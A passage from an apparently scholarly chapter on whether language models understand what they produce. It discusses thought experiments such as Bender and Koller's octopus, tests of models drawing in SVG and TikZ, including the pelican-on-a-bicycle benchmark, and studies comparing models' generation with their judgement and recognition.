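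Block replies that anyone who saves the definition by excluding enormous tables has conceded that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine, which is what he set out to show. He is right about the definition, but his argument does little to weaken behaviour as evidence. A perfect table would produce a sensible conversation every time, so no conversation could count against the possibility that we are talking to one. We can still reject that possibility, because physics makes it practically certain that no such table is at the other end. Shieber also accepts that passing the test does not logically imply intelligence, but argues that the test can reveal whether the extra conditions for intelligence are met.

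### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked what a system could learn about meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is excellent at finding patterns, and in time he can predict how one islander will answer the other. He then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

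The octopus manages small talk well. When the islander sends instructions for a catapult that fires coconuts and asks what he thinks, he can get by with general praise, because he has seen what usually follows such messages. But then she writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from the sticks she has. According to Bender and Koller, he can't help, because he has no idea what bears or sticks are.

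Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus receives only the expressions, so they conclude that it cannot learn this relation. The same would hold for a language model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller tried the islander's request on GPT-2, an earlier language model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. They have trained on far more than two people's messages, including many manuals and stories about bears, and many of them have also trained on pictures. The octopus might also have done better if it had tapped every cable in the world. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice comes from human writers who knew about bears, and that their argument was about meaning rather than performance.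 But then the bear example doesn't support their argument, which rests on their definition of meaning.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning involves more than a connection with things. The word "unicorn" is meaningful, although it refers to nothing. On their view, much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts, which resembles Brandom's account of understanding as a mastery of inferences. Language models may have learnt many of these roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that whether a model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so knowing that it was trained to predict text does not settle the question. Researchers have since looked for evidence inside networks.

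This reply works better for some concepts than others. A haiku is made of words, so a system that knows only text could know most of what there is to know about the form. Text may leave out more about colour. Knut Nordby, who had no colour vision, could presumably have said that scarlet is a shade of red and that nothing is red and green all over, but by his own account he did not fully understand colours.

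### No understanding, no proof and no reference

These three thought experiments have different conclusions, though people sometimes cite them all as showing that machines only seem to understand. Searle concludes that nothing understands simply because it runs a program, however well it behaves. Block concludes only that behaviour does not prove intelligence. He thinks some symbol-manipulating machines would be intelligent, and he criticised Searle's argument when it came out. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn from text alone what words refer to. Their argument allows that it might learn grammar perfectly well. Unlike Searle's, their argument would not apply to a system that had also learnt from a camera.

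In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen challenged the conclusion about reference, arguing that a language model's words may refer to things because the text it trained on has the right history. They drew on a tradition that includes Saul Kripke, who observed that someone who knows only that Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still refer to him. That person got the name from other speakers, in a chain that leads back to Feynman. By this standard the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts. But the person in Kripke's example knows almost nothing about Feynman, so a model whose words refer to things may still understand very little.

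Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, also in 2024, considered whether a language model might be more like a library than a librarian. A library contains meaningful text but doesn't mean anything by it. They argued that even new sentences from a model could inherit their meaning from the human text it was trained on. This is harder to argue when a model makes up a name for something new, since no human has used that name for it. One explanation is that the model has something like an intention to name it, though they point out that very simple creatures might have intentions in this sense.

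Others disagree about whether the models think at all. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not, because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. It is hard to say how rational a thinker has to be, since people often respond badly to their evidence too. In 2025 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the opposite view, that sophisticated language models have beliefs, knowledge and understanding. They observe that the models answer questions and make suggestions. Since answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing it involves believing it, they infer that the models have knowledge and beliefs too.

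Block's table does not refute Cappelen and Dever, because they treat behaviour as evidence of understanding and don't define understanding as behaviour. The weak step in their argument is the first, that the model answers questions. The woman with carbon monoxide poisoning also seemed to answer people when she was only completing familiar phrases. Whether a model is answering in the full sense depends on what else could have produced the reply, which varies from question to question.

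In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) notes that some people who believe language models have passed the test infer that the models are intelligent, while others deny it. The two groups can agree about every transcript. His subtitle alludes to Turing's forecast that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now speak that way, but others still contradict them.

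## Language models that draw by writing code

Bender and Koller's octopus had never seen a coconut, and neither has a language model trained only on text. Such a model can still draw one, because text can describe a picture exactly. SVG, a format that web designers use for icons, describes pictures in code. So do TikZ, which scientists use for diagrams in their papers, and Processing, which many artists and students use. The model writes the code and an ordinary program turns it into a picture, which the model may never see. Here is a short example in SVG:

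```
<svg viewBox="0 0 500 300">
  <path d="M150 180 L200 120 L250 120 L350 180" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
</svg>
```

The first line of code sets up a canvas 500 units wide and 300 high. In the second, M puts the pen 150 units from the left edge and 180 from the top, and each L draws a straight line to a new point. The path rises to the right, runs level for a short way and comes down more gently, so the shape looks like a lopsided hill with a flat top.

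A DeepSeek model wrote this path in May 2025 as part of a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and labelled it "Bicycle Frame". The programmer Simon Willison posted the original code, which also sets the line's colour and thickness, as simonw (2025). Most real bicycle frames consist of two triangles, so the hill-shaped line is not a very good drawing of one. Lawson's students made comparable mistakes when they drew bicycles in pencil, though they had seen plenty of them.

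Drawing a thing in code requires knowing what parts it has and working out where each one goes. Suppose a model has drawn a pelican's head as a circle with its centre at (200, 100) and a radius of 30. If the beak points left, it should start near (170, 100). A beak that starts at (100, 170) will be detached from the head. A model that cannot see the picture has to place the beak using only the numbers.

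### GPT-4's unicorn

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4, trained only on text, to draw a unicorn in TikZ. It produced a clumsy but recognizable unicorn made of ovals and other simple shapes. According to *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), Bubeck and colleagues took the drawing as evidence that the model understood visual and geometric concepts.

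To check whether GPT-4 had memorised its code for drawing a unicorn, researchers deleted the part that drew the horn and asked the model to put it back. GPT-4 drew the horn on the unicorn's head, which meant working out without help which shape was the head and where its top was. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 had some grasp of what a unicorn is.

This evidence is weaker if the code given to GPT-4 included comments labelling each part of the drawing, as programmers' code often does. GPT-4 could then have put the horn next to the shape marked "head" without working out anything else about the picture. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also object that the original drawing came from a single prompt and only required the model to produce text, which it was trained to do.

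Newer models draw much better than GPT-4 did, and most of the leading ones have also trained on pictures. But people still disagree about what drawings like GPT-4's unicorn show, because GPT-4 could have produced it in several ways. It might have stored a prototype, a standard way of drawing a unicorn or a horse learned from code in its training data. It might have had a structured concept, which represented a unicorn's parts and how they fit together and let it rearrange them. Or it might have learned enough about space from text to work out a drawing that wasn't in its training data. People have often written that a unicorn's horn is on its forehead, and plenty of code shows that a larger second coordinate means higher up in TikZ but lower down in SVG.

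These explanations can all be partly true. But a model that has only a stored prototype should do badly at drawing a familiar object in an unfamiliar position.

### Drawing a house upside down

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule or condition changed. They chose 100 objects from lists of emoji and asked models to draw each one in Processing, upright, flipped upside down, or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. They banned commands that rotate a whole drawing at once. They then turned the drawings back upright, and four people judged whether each one matched its object.

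A model might fail just because it had misunderstood the instruction. The researchers therefore also asked for a straight line at the top of the canvas, to be turned along with the object. A model that ignored the words "upside down" would leave the line at the top. GPT-4's results, without a request to reason step by step, were as follows:

| | Upright | Upside down | Turned 90° | Turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
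| Object drawn correctly | 82% | 57% | 59% | 53% |
| Control line drawn correctly | 100% | 99% | 55% | 89% |

GPT-4 nearly always put the line in the right place when it drew upside down, so misunderstanding the instruction does not explain the fall in accuracy from 82% to 57%. The result for 90-degree rotation is less clear, because GPT-4 often got the line wrong too. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it turned the line correctly 87% of the time but drew only 47% of the objects correctly, compared with 86% upright.

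Turning a drawing upside down requires only subtraction. On a canvas 300 units high, a point 180 units from the top moves to 300 − 180 = 120 units from the top. The DeepSeek model's bicycle frame therefore becomes "M150 120 L200 180 L250 180 L350 120". If GPT-4 had planned each upright drawing and then converted the heights correctly, its upside-down drawings should have been about as good as its upright ones.

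The judges also noted which objects have a right way up. For these objects, GPT-4's score fell from about 90% when asked to draw them upright to 45% when asked to draw them upside down. For the others, it fell only from 72% to 69%. This suggests that GPT-4 often ignored the instruction and drew the object as usual, which the judges could count as a mistake only if the object had a right way up. Wu and colleagues show a house and a penguin that GPT-4 drew upright, and a cake and a unicorn that it drew as nearly meaningless shapes.

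For many objects, GPT-4 seems to have had a practised way of drawing that it could not easily adapt, like the younger children who could draw an ordinary house but could vary it only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 still correctly drew upside down nearly half of the objects that have a right way up. Its training data may have included some of these upside-down drawings, but probably not all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can both contribute to an answer.

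They accept that people might also do worse at first, but think people would succeed with enough time. A person could draw the house upright and then turn the paper round.

### A pelican on a bicycle

Another way to get past a stored prototype is to ask for a combination that nobody is likely to have drawn. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) began asking every model he tried, starting with 16, to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed for models to train on. An early drawing by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle.

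A model that can draw a pelican and a bicycle separately may still fail to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, because the pelican has to sit on the saddle and reach the pedals. Some models plan the drawing in words before they write the code. A transcript posted in August 2025 (simonw, 2025) begins with such a plan, in which the model proposes circles for the wheels and rectangles for the frame. Breaking the bicycle into parts and choosing a shape for each suggests that the model has a structured concept of a bicycle. But a model could also be reciting a familiar list of parts, and rectangles are an odd choice for a bicycle frame.

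The pelican test soon became famous, and in 2025 Google showed a pelican on a bicycle in a keynote. AI companies now had a reason to train their models on drawings of pelicans on bicycles, and Willison's posts were full of examples. If a model has trained on many such drawings, a good pelican shows much less about what else it can draw.

In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replies that he would catch a lab that did this. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other creatures on other vehicles and see whether those drawings were much worse. He adds that even the best pelicans still looked laughable.

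Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested whether models had been trained specifically to draw pelicans on bicycles, using 1,008 drawings of 48 combinations of animals and vehicles. He found no model whose pelicans on bicycles were noticeably better than its other drawings. This is good evidence against such narrow training, but it can't rule out that companies have trained their models on SVG drawings in general, which would improve all the combinations.

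General training of that sort would weaken the argument that the ability grew out of a wider knowledge of the world. It would not make the drawings fake, because a model that can put any animal on any vehicle has learnt something more useful than one picture. One reader of Castillo's results noticed that the bicycles all faced right, even when the animals on them faced left. This suggests that the models at least sometimes combined a stock bicycle with a separate animal.

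### Recognising a drawing from its code

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested both drawing and recognition. They asked two versions of GPT-3.5 and a text-only GPT-4 to draw shapes, 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 scenes, using four drawing languages. The models managed some unusual requests, such as a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. The models did worse on scenes than on simple shapes, and had trouble with textures, exact arrangements of shapes and the digits from 0 to 9.

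For the recognition test, people had two minutes to draw an object or a scene on a screen while software recorded their strokes as Processing code. The code was new and had no comments that would give the answer away. The models then had to choose the right description from five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Objects (162 drawings) | Scenes (113 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci (GPT-3.5) | 13.6% | 22.1% |
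| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on scenes is clearly better than guessing. The model identified 43 of the 113 scenes, while guessing would get about 23 right. GPT-4, which drew better, identified 24.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that models can fail to recognise concepts that they draw very well. The drawings the models failed to recognise tended to be unusual, as one would expect if the models had stored prototypes that fitted their own drawings but not other people's.

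GPT-4's failure to recognise the drawings is weak evidence that it lacked the concepts. The models had to recognise other people's drawings, not their own, so the style changed along with the task. A person who recognises a sketch of a frog at a glance would probably also fail if given only the coordinates of its lines. GPT-4 may have known what a frog looks like but been unable to recognise one from code, much as C.K. knew about objects he could not recognise in line drawings.

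Other results from the same study are evidence against the idea that the models have a single fixed prototype for each concept. When the researchers asked for the same thing several times, the drawings varied a good deal. The researchers also repeatedly told GPT-3.5 that its code did not accurately represent the concept, and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, its drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's and better than the best of 20 separate attempts. It improved them without seeing the pictures, often by adding a few features at a time.

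Sharma and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network on the models' drawings. With a simple classifier on top, it sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 36% accuracy, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 56% for one trained on real photographs. A network trained on texture-rich images from a large collection of other programs reached 45%. The 36% result therefore doesn't show that the drawings contain a lot of knowledge about objects, since a picture can evidently be useful for this kind of training without being a good drawing of anything.

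Later models were better at reading code. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, asked models 4,340 multiple-choice questions about 1,085 SVG drawings, giving them only the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 67% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. It answered 89% of the questions about colour correctly, but only 51% of those about what the whole drawing represented. Colours are easier because SVG code usually states them outright.

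To test whether the models had memorised the files, the researchers moved and rotated each drawing slightly, which changed all its coordinates. Claude's score fell by only two or three points, so Claude can't have depended on remembering the exact coordinates. It could still have recognised a familiar sequence of shapes and colours, since moving a drawing does not change those. Consistency alone does not show understanding either. One small model, Gemma 1.1 2B, gave the same answer about 95% of the time when a drawing moved, but only 31% of its answers were correct.

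Digits were hard for models to read in code as well as to draw. Qiu and colleagues wrote 1,000 SVG programs that produced digits like handwritten ones. People easily recognise the drawn digits, but GPT-4o identified 13% from the code, when guessing would get 10%. Each stroke has some thickness, so the code for a 1 describes a long, thin loop, which a model has to tell from the rounder loop of a 0.

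Models sometimes answer questions about an image more accurately from its code than from the picture. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Qiu and colleagues made a similar picture in which one circle really was much larger. OpenAI's o1 compared the circles correctly when given the code but wrongly when given the picture, perhaps because it recalled the illusion. The code can be used to answer the question just by comparing two numbers, so the correct answer is little evidence that o1 had worked out what the picture looked like.

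*SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that complicated drawings were much harder for models to read than simple ones. GPT-4o correctly answered 83% of questions about the visible features of simple drawings, but only 36% for drawings of medium complexity and 42% for the most complex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% on simple drawings to 33% on the most complex, though it correctly answered 71% of questions about what the most complex drawings meant or were for.

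Claude could apparently tell what an icon was for without reliably knowing its colours and shapes. It may have recognised the icon from a few typical parts, or the answer choices may have helped. Judging by the percentages, each test on the most complex drawings probably had only 45 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Drawing with unfamiliar tools

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested whether models could draw without the graphics code they had trained on. They gave 14 models a canvas with a shape already on it, such as a curved line or the outline of a pair of scissors, and asked for the most original drawing that used it. The models called separate tools to draw lines, circles and other shapes, and saw the canvas after each turn. Online raters scored 2,100 of these drawings and 300 by people, without knowing which were which.

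On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' drawings averaged 0.56 for creativity, compared with 0.41 for the people's drawings. For recognisability, the models averaged 0.45 and the people 0.53. GPT-6 Astra's drawings scored above the people's average on both measures, with 0.81 for creativity and 0.73 for recognisability.

The instructions asked for originality, so the lower average for recognisability does not show that the models were unable to draw recognisable things. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna what to draw, the recognisability of its drawings rose from 0.33 to 0.51, close to the human average. Luna's drawings scored only slightly higher for creativity when it could write SVG (0.68) than when it used the tools (0.61), so its ability to draw does not depend on SVG in particular. But the tools also use coordinates, so much of what a model learns from SVG should carry over to them.

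Each model often drew the same few subjects. Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in 75 of its 150 trials, and Astra drew a snail in 36. The models seem to have reused some prototypes, but they also had to adapt them to 30 different starting shapes. Turning both a zigzag and a pair of scissors into a snail requires knowing more than one way to draw one.

All 14 models can take in pictures, so their drawings are poor evidence of what a system can learn about space from text alone. Drawings by the older, text-only GPT-4 are better evidence. It drew 82 of Wu and colleagues' 100 upright objects correctly, but its training text very probably included drawing code that people had written while looking at the results. A line of code that draws a circle, with the comment "head" beside it, specifies where the head goes, which ordinary sentences about heads rarely do. Bender and Koller's octopus could likewise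 have learnt a good deal about the shape of a coconut palm if the islanders' messages had included SVG files.

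## Models questioned about what they have just produced

GPT-4 could draw many objects that it could not recognise from the code of other people's drawings. A fairer test is to ask a model about its own work, as *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did with two leading language models of 2023. Its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", reverses Feynman's line.

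People nearly always need a basic understanding of a subject before they can produce expert work on it. West and colleagues propose that AI models are different. Because models train directly on expert work, they may learn to produce similar work without understanding it as well as a human expert would. For a given task t, the hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(m₁, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m₂, t) > ε

Here g measures how well a person or model generates answers, u measures how well they do on tests of understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. The model m₁ generates the answers and m₂ takes the tests, though for text they are the same model. In words, if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will do clearly better on tests of whether they understand it.

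The formula compares a model's understanding with people's, not with the model's own ability to generate. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 80% of the time and picks the right answer from a list 85% of the time, while people score 75% and 95%. The hypothesis still holds even though the model picks answers better than it writes them, because people pick much better than the model despite writing slightly worse.

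### Choosing the right answer

In selective evaluation, a model answers a question in its own words and separately tries to pick the right answer to the same question from a list. In one example, Austin had a rough day at work, decided to go to a bar and had a drink, and the model has to explain why he did this. GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the frustrations of the day. Given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar".

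Between July and September 2023, West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 examples from each of 13 datasets. The datasets covered common sense, dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising and judging whether one statement supports another. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took the multiple-choice tests and judged whether the written answers were acceptable. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 both models did.

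The people who wrote the human answers were not the people who took the tests. The workers rated reference answers that came with the datasets, and these were often short options because most of the datasets were multiple-choice tests. Such answers do not show how well a person writes when asked for a full reply. Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers for being longer, more elegant or more informative. The formula is about how well people who write as well as GPT-4 would choose, and the study therefore did not measure this.

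The human scores for choosing also overstate how well a typical person would do. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. The workers were also the 130 best performers in a qualifying round. Some of the gap between models and humans may therefore come from comparing one model with the combined answers of three people selected for doing well.

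GPT-4 did much worse when the wrong options were harder to rule out. On a dataset of news summaries, it picked the correct summary of an article 100% of the time when the other summaries were about different articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People's accuracy stayed high. To create the subtle errors, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in an article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version.

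There were three wrong summaries for each right one, so guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored lower, which suggests that something about the wrong summaries made it more likely to choose them. It may have been the style, since GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and a person had written the right one. If GPT-4 chose by style, it still failed at the task of finding the accurate summary, but its score would not show that it was unable to find the errors.

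Multiple choice also tests more than understanding, because a model has to match its answer to someone else's wording. "Settle down" is an odd way to say that Austin wanted to relax. GPT-4 chose the wrong option, but its own explanation of his behaviour was fine, and I would not conclude from the mistake that it didn't know why people go to bars after work.

### Questions about its own text

In interrogative evaluation, a model answers questions about something it has written, much as in the oral examination Turing described. West and colleagues gave a model a news summary and had it write an article to match. They then showed it the article and asked it to pick the best summary from several options. In two similar tests, the model wrote the beginning of a conversation or scene and then had to pick the right continuation. The researchers used only texts that human raters had approved. GPT-3.5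 and GPT-4 made frequent mistakes, and people did better on the same texts.

These readers had not written the texts either. West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people would answer nearly every question about their own writing correctly. This is plausible for a short story, but less so for harder material, such as the programs that some of Lehtinen's students struggled to explain.

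The researchers also questioned GPT-4 about three stories it had written. They were looking for simple questions it got wrong, so the results do not show how often it made mistakes. Some of its answers were plainly confused. In a story about three scientists who build a spaceship, GPT-4 said that the scientists studied blueprints before deciding to build it, then that they studied them because they were planning to build it.

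Other supposed mistakes are debatable. In another story, three friends decide to build a house after years of "saving money and sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, sketches it. When the researchers asked how many times Bob had sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions him sketching it once. They marked this wrong because, in their reading, Bob had sketched many designs over the years. But the story does not say that the earlier sketches were Bob's, or that they showed this house.

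A human author might know how many sketches Bob had made even if she had left the number out of the story. GPT-4 had only the text, so the questions mostly tested how well it could read a story it had written.

Models are also poor at telling whether they wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models rarely said yes when asked whether a text was theirs, and did little better than guessing at naming which of ten models had written it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), however, found that all five models it tested were less uncertain about the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The effect was largest in the biggest models and essentially absent in the smallest. A familiar style might explain this even if the model can't tell who wrote the text.

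In any case, as C.K.'s drawings showed, failing to recognise one's own work is not the same as failing to understand it.

### Pictures from one model and answers from another

West and colleagues also tested images, but they used Midjourney to make the pictures and other models to interpret them. CLIP and OpenCLIP chose which of two pictures fitted a description, while BLIP-2, Bing Chat and Bard answered questions about pictures. In one example, Midjourney drew a mountain goat on a rock, and a model that was shown the picture answered that it was not a mountain goat. A different model made this mistake, so the mistake does not show that Midjourney failed to understand what it had drawn.

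The researchers say their hypothesis allows one model to make the images and another to read them. It then becomes a claim about AI technology in general, that image generators were further ahead of ordinary people than image-reading models were. Even this claim depends on the assumption that the average person could not match Midjourney's style, because the researchers did not measure how well people make images.

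Midjourney's pictures were stylish but often did not fit the description. Given four attempts at each description, it produced at least one matching picture for 63% to 85% of them, depending on the dataset. One version of CLIP chose the better of two pictures 79% to 86% of the time. These scores are not directly comparable, because random guessing would choose the better picture half the time, but they do not show that making a correct picture was easier for AI than recognising one. *GENIUS* (2026) also describes newer image models that can answer questions about a drawing task but fail to carry it out.

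### Why production might run ahead

West and colleagues suggest several explanations for their results but leave it to others to test them. Training rewards a model for producing text like the text it has seen, and encourages understanding only when understanding helps the model do that. A model also learns from a vast number of authors, so it may get the style and general shape of a document right but neglect details that a single author would keep straight.

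Models are also trained on far more text than any person could read. The average reader would need over 32 years to read Wikipedia alone. So a model may be able to reuse a known solution when a person would have to work one out. Finally, developers may favour designs that are good at generating, because people find generating hard and so value it more.

A result in the study's appendix complicates these explanations. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write text that followed exact rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth (for example, "We found soft sand on the beach after our math"). GPT-4 often broke the harder rules but was often better at judging whether its text had followed them. Judging such a sentence only requires counting its words, without the planning ahead needed to write it. So even in 2023, whether GPT-4 was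 better at producing or judging depended on the task.

### Marking trivia answers

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can answer a question can also mark other models' answers to it. In December 2023, the researchers asked three models 905 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand. Each model then marked, without an answer key, the answers of the other two and of a weaker model, Vicuna-13b.

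A model that approved every answer would get a fairly good score for marking, because most of the answers were right. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of that score, calculated from the share of each model's answers that were correct:

| Model | Answering | Marking other models' answers | Approving every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
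| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

PaLM-2 approved nearly every answer it marked. It seems to be better at marking than answering, but it would have done about as well by approving everything. Even on questions it had answered correctly, it approved 84% of the wrong answers from other models, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4. Of the three, only GPT-4 was clearly better at marking than a model that approved everything.

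GPT-4 scored lower at marking answers than at answering questions, mostly because of the answers from Vicuna, which got fewer than half the questions right. Vicuna often added new questions to its answers, which made them hard to mark. When GPT-4 marked the answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, it was right 87% or 88% of the time, about the same as when it answered the questions itself.

Still, GPT-4's marking did not always match its own answers. It failed to mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct, much as other models sometimes reject their own examples of a concept. It also accepted 35 of 45 correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Oh and colleagues call such marking unfaithful because it does not reflect what the model apparently knew when it answered. But a person who cannot remember who won the Oscar for *The Philadelphia Story* may also recognise the answer at once on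 hearing James Stewart's name.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Models can learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it, according to *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). The paper distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap in which judging is easier than producing. In a factual gap, a model can confirm a fact it cannot supply. In a computational gap, it can check a solution it cannot find, as with the P versus NP problem. In an aesthetic gap, it can prefer writing better than its own.

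To study factual gaps, the researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen, for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten differently worded statements of each fact. After each pass through the statements, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct.

All eight models learned to judge the invented facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, a model could judge them much better than chance while producing almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, but in one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented ones but kept more of their ability to judge them.

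This is evidence against the idea that training on text always favours production over judgement. The new training text contained only plain statements, no questions of either kind. But in their earlier training the models had learnt to answer questions, which may have made judging easier.

The researchers then replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and trained the models on it. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to judge each answer, they still marked the old one correct as well as the new one.

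This suggests that the models judged partly by familiarity, accepting both pairs of names because they had encountered both. Accepting both was sometimes reasonable, because a disease can have two cures and the new statements did not rule out the old ones. But leading models made a similar mistake with the American pop chart, where only one song can hold a position in a given week. They were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was another song from the top ten.

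If a model can judge facts by familiarity, judging more facts correctly than it can produce does not show that it understands them better. A pupil can likewise recognise the date of a battle in a list without knowing anything else about the battle.

Davidson and colleagues also measured the gap in leading models of 2026, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 produced the correct fact 45% of the time and judged statements correctly 73% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 65% and 83%. Half of the statements were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed about the rest would judge correctly

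0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725

of the time, or about 73%. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 83%. On average, then, these gaps are about as large as they would be if each model knew the same facts in both tests and guessed otherwise.

The averages can hide a real difference on particular facts. Asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. If it had known only those scores and guessed when judging the rest, its judgements would have been right 75% of the time. Instead, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. It probably knew enough about these games to recognise some scores it could not recall.

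These findings are compatible with those of West and colleagues. West's hypothesis compares models with people, while the generation–verification gap compares a model's judging with its own producing. A model can judge better than it produces and still judge worse than people do. The difficulty of judging also depends on the wrong answers offered, since it is easier to reject Banana as the capital of France than to reject London. Davidson and colleagues add that West's tasks were different in kind from factual recall, and that nobody yet knows exactly when and why models judge better than they produce in some cases and worse in others.

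### Newer models

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models can use step-by-step reasoning to check each option before they answer. But *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that such models, including GPT-6 Astra, could still be much better at solving maths problems than at checking solutions. The researchers added simple mistakes to the reasoning in solutions to maths problems, but left the correct final answers unchanged. In an invented example, a solution might say that 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 5 = 70, so 12 × 15 = 180. The final answer is right, but 12 × 5 is 60, not 70.

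The models solved at least 90% of the problems themselves. They were about as accurate at judging solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. But when a solution had flawed reasoning and a right answer, they rated it flawless between 17% and 48% of the time.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* suggests that the models often judge a solution by working out the answer themselves and checking whether it matches. Probes of the models' internal activity give this explanation some support. They detected some information about whether reasoning was valid, but they did not reliably identify these particular solutions as invalid.

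This shows that a model's approval of a solution is weak evidence that it has followed every step. I don't think it is strong evidence that the models do not understand arithmetic, since they could solve the problems. The researchers had altered the solutions, so the result also does not show how often models overlook mistakes in their own work.

Other recent tests find the opposite gap, with models better at judging answers than at producing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing all the acceptable answers. For example, it is easy to confirm that the digits of 64 add up to ten, but someone listing all nine such numbers below 100 might miss one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 had smaller gaps than weaker models on the simplest tasks when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but still had a large gap on computer code.

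The gap closed when the researchers switched reasoning on for 120 tasks with rules that a model could carry out. But more reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 or Gemini recall more facts in the tests by Davidson and colleagues. This makes sense, because a model can find a missing number by trying the possibilities, but it cannot work out a fact it doesn't have, such as last week's lottery numbers. More reasoning even made GPT-5.4 more willing to accept statements, both true and false.

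## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

GPT-4o can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Researchers gave it a poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It suggested "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) collects many failures of this kind. The researchers started from a model's definition of a concept and tested whether the model could use the concept, whereas West and colleagues had questioned models about texts the models had written. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such failures undermine developers' common practice of giving models exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American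 pupils take, and treating a good score as evidence that the model understands the subject.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

No exam on haiku can include every possible poem. To explain why a short exam still works for people, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns each text 1 if it fits the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Even ten poems allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the interpretations they might actually have form a much smaller set, F_h.

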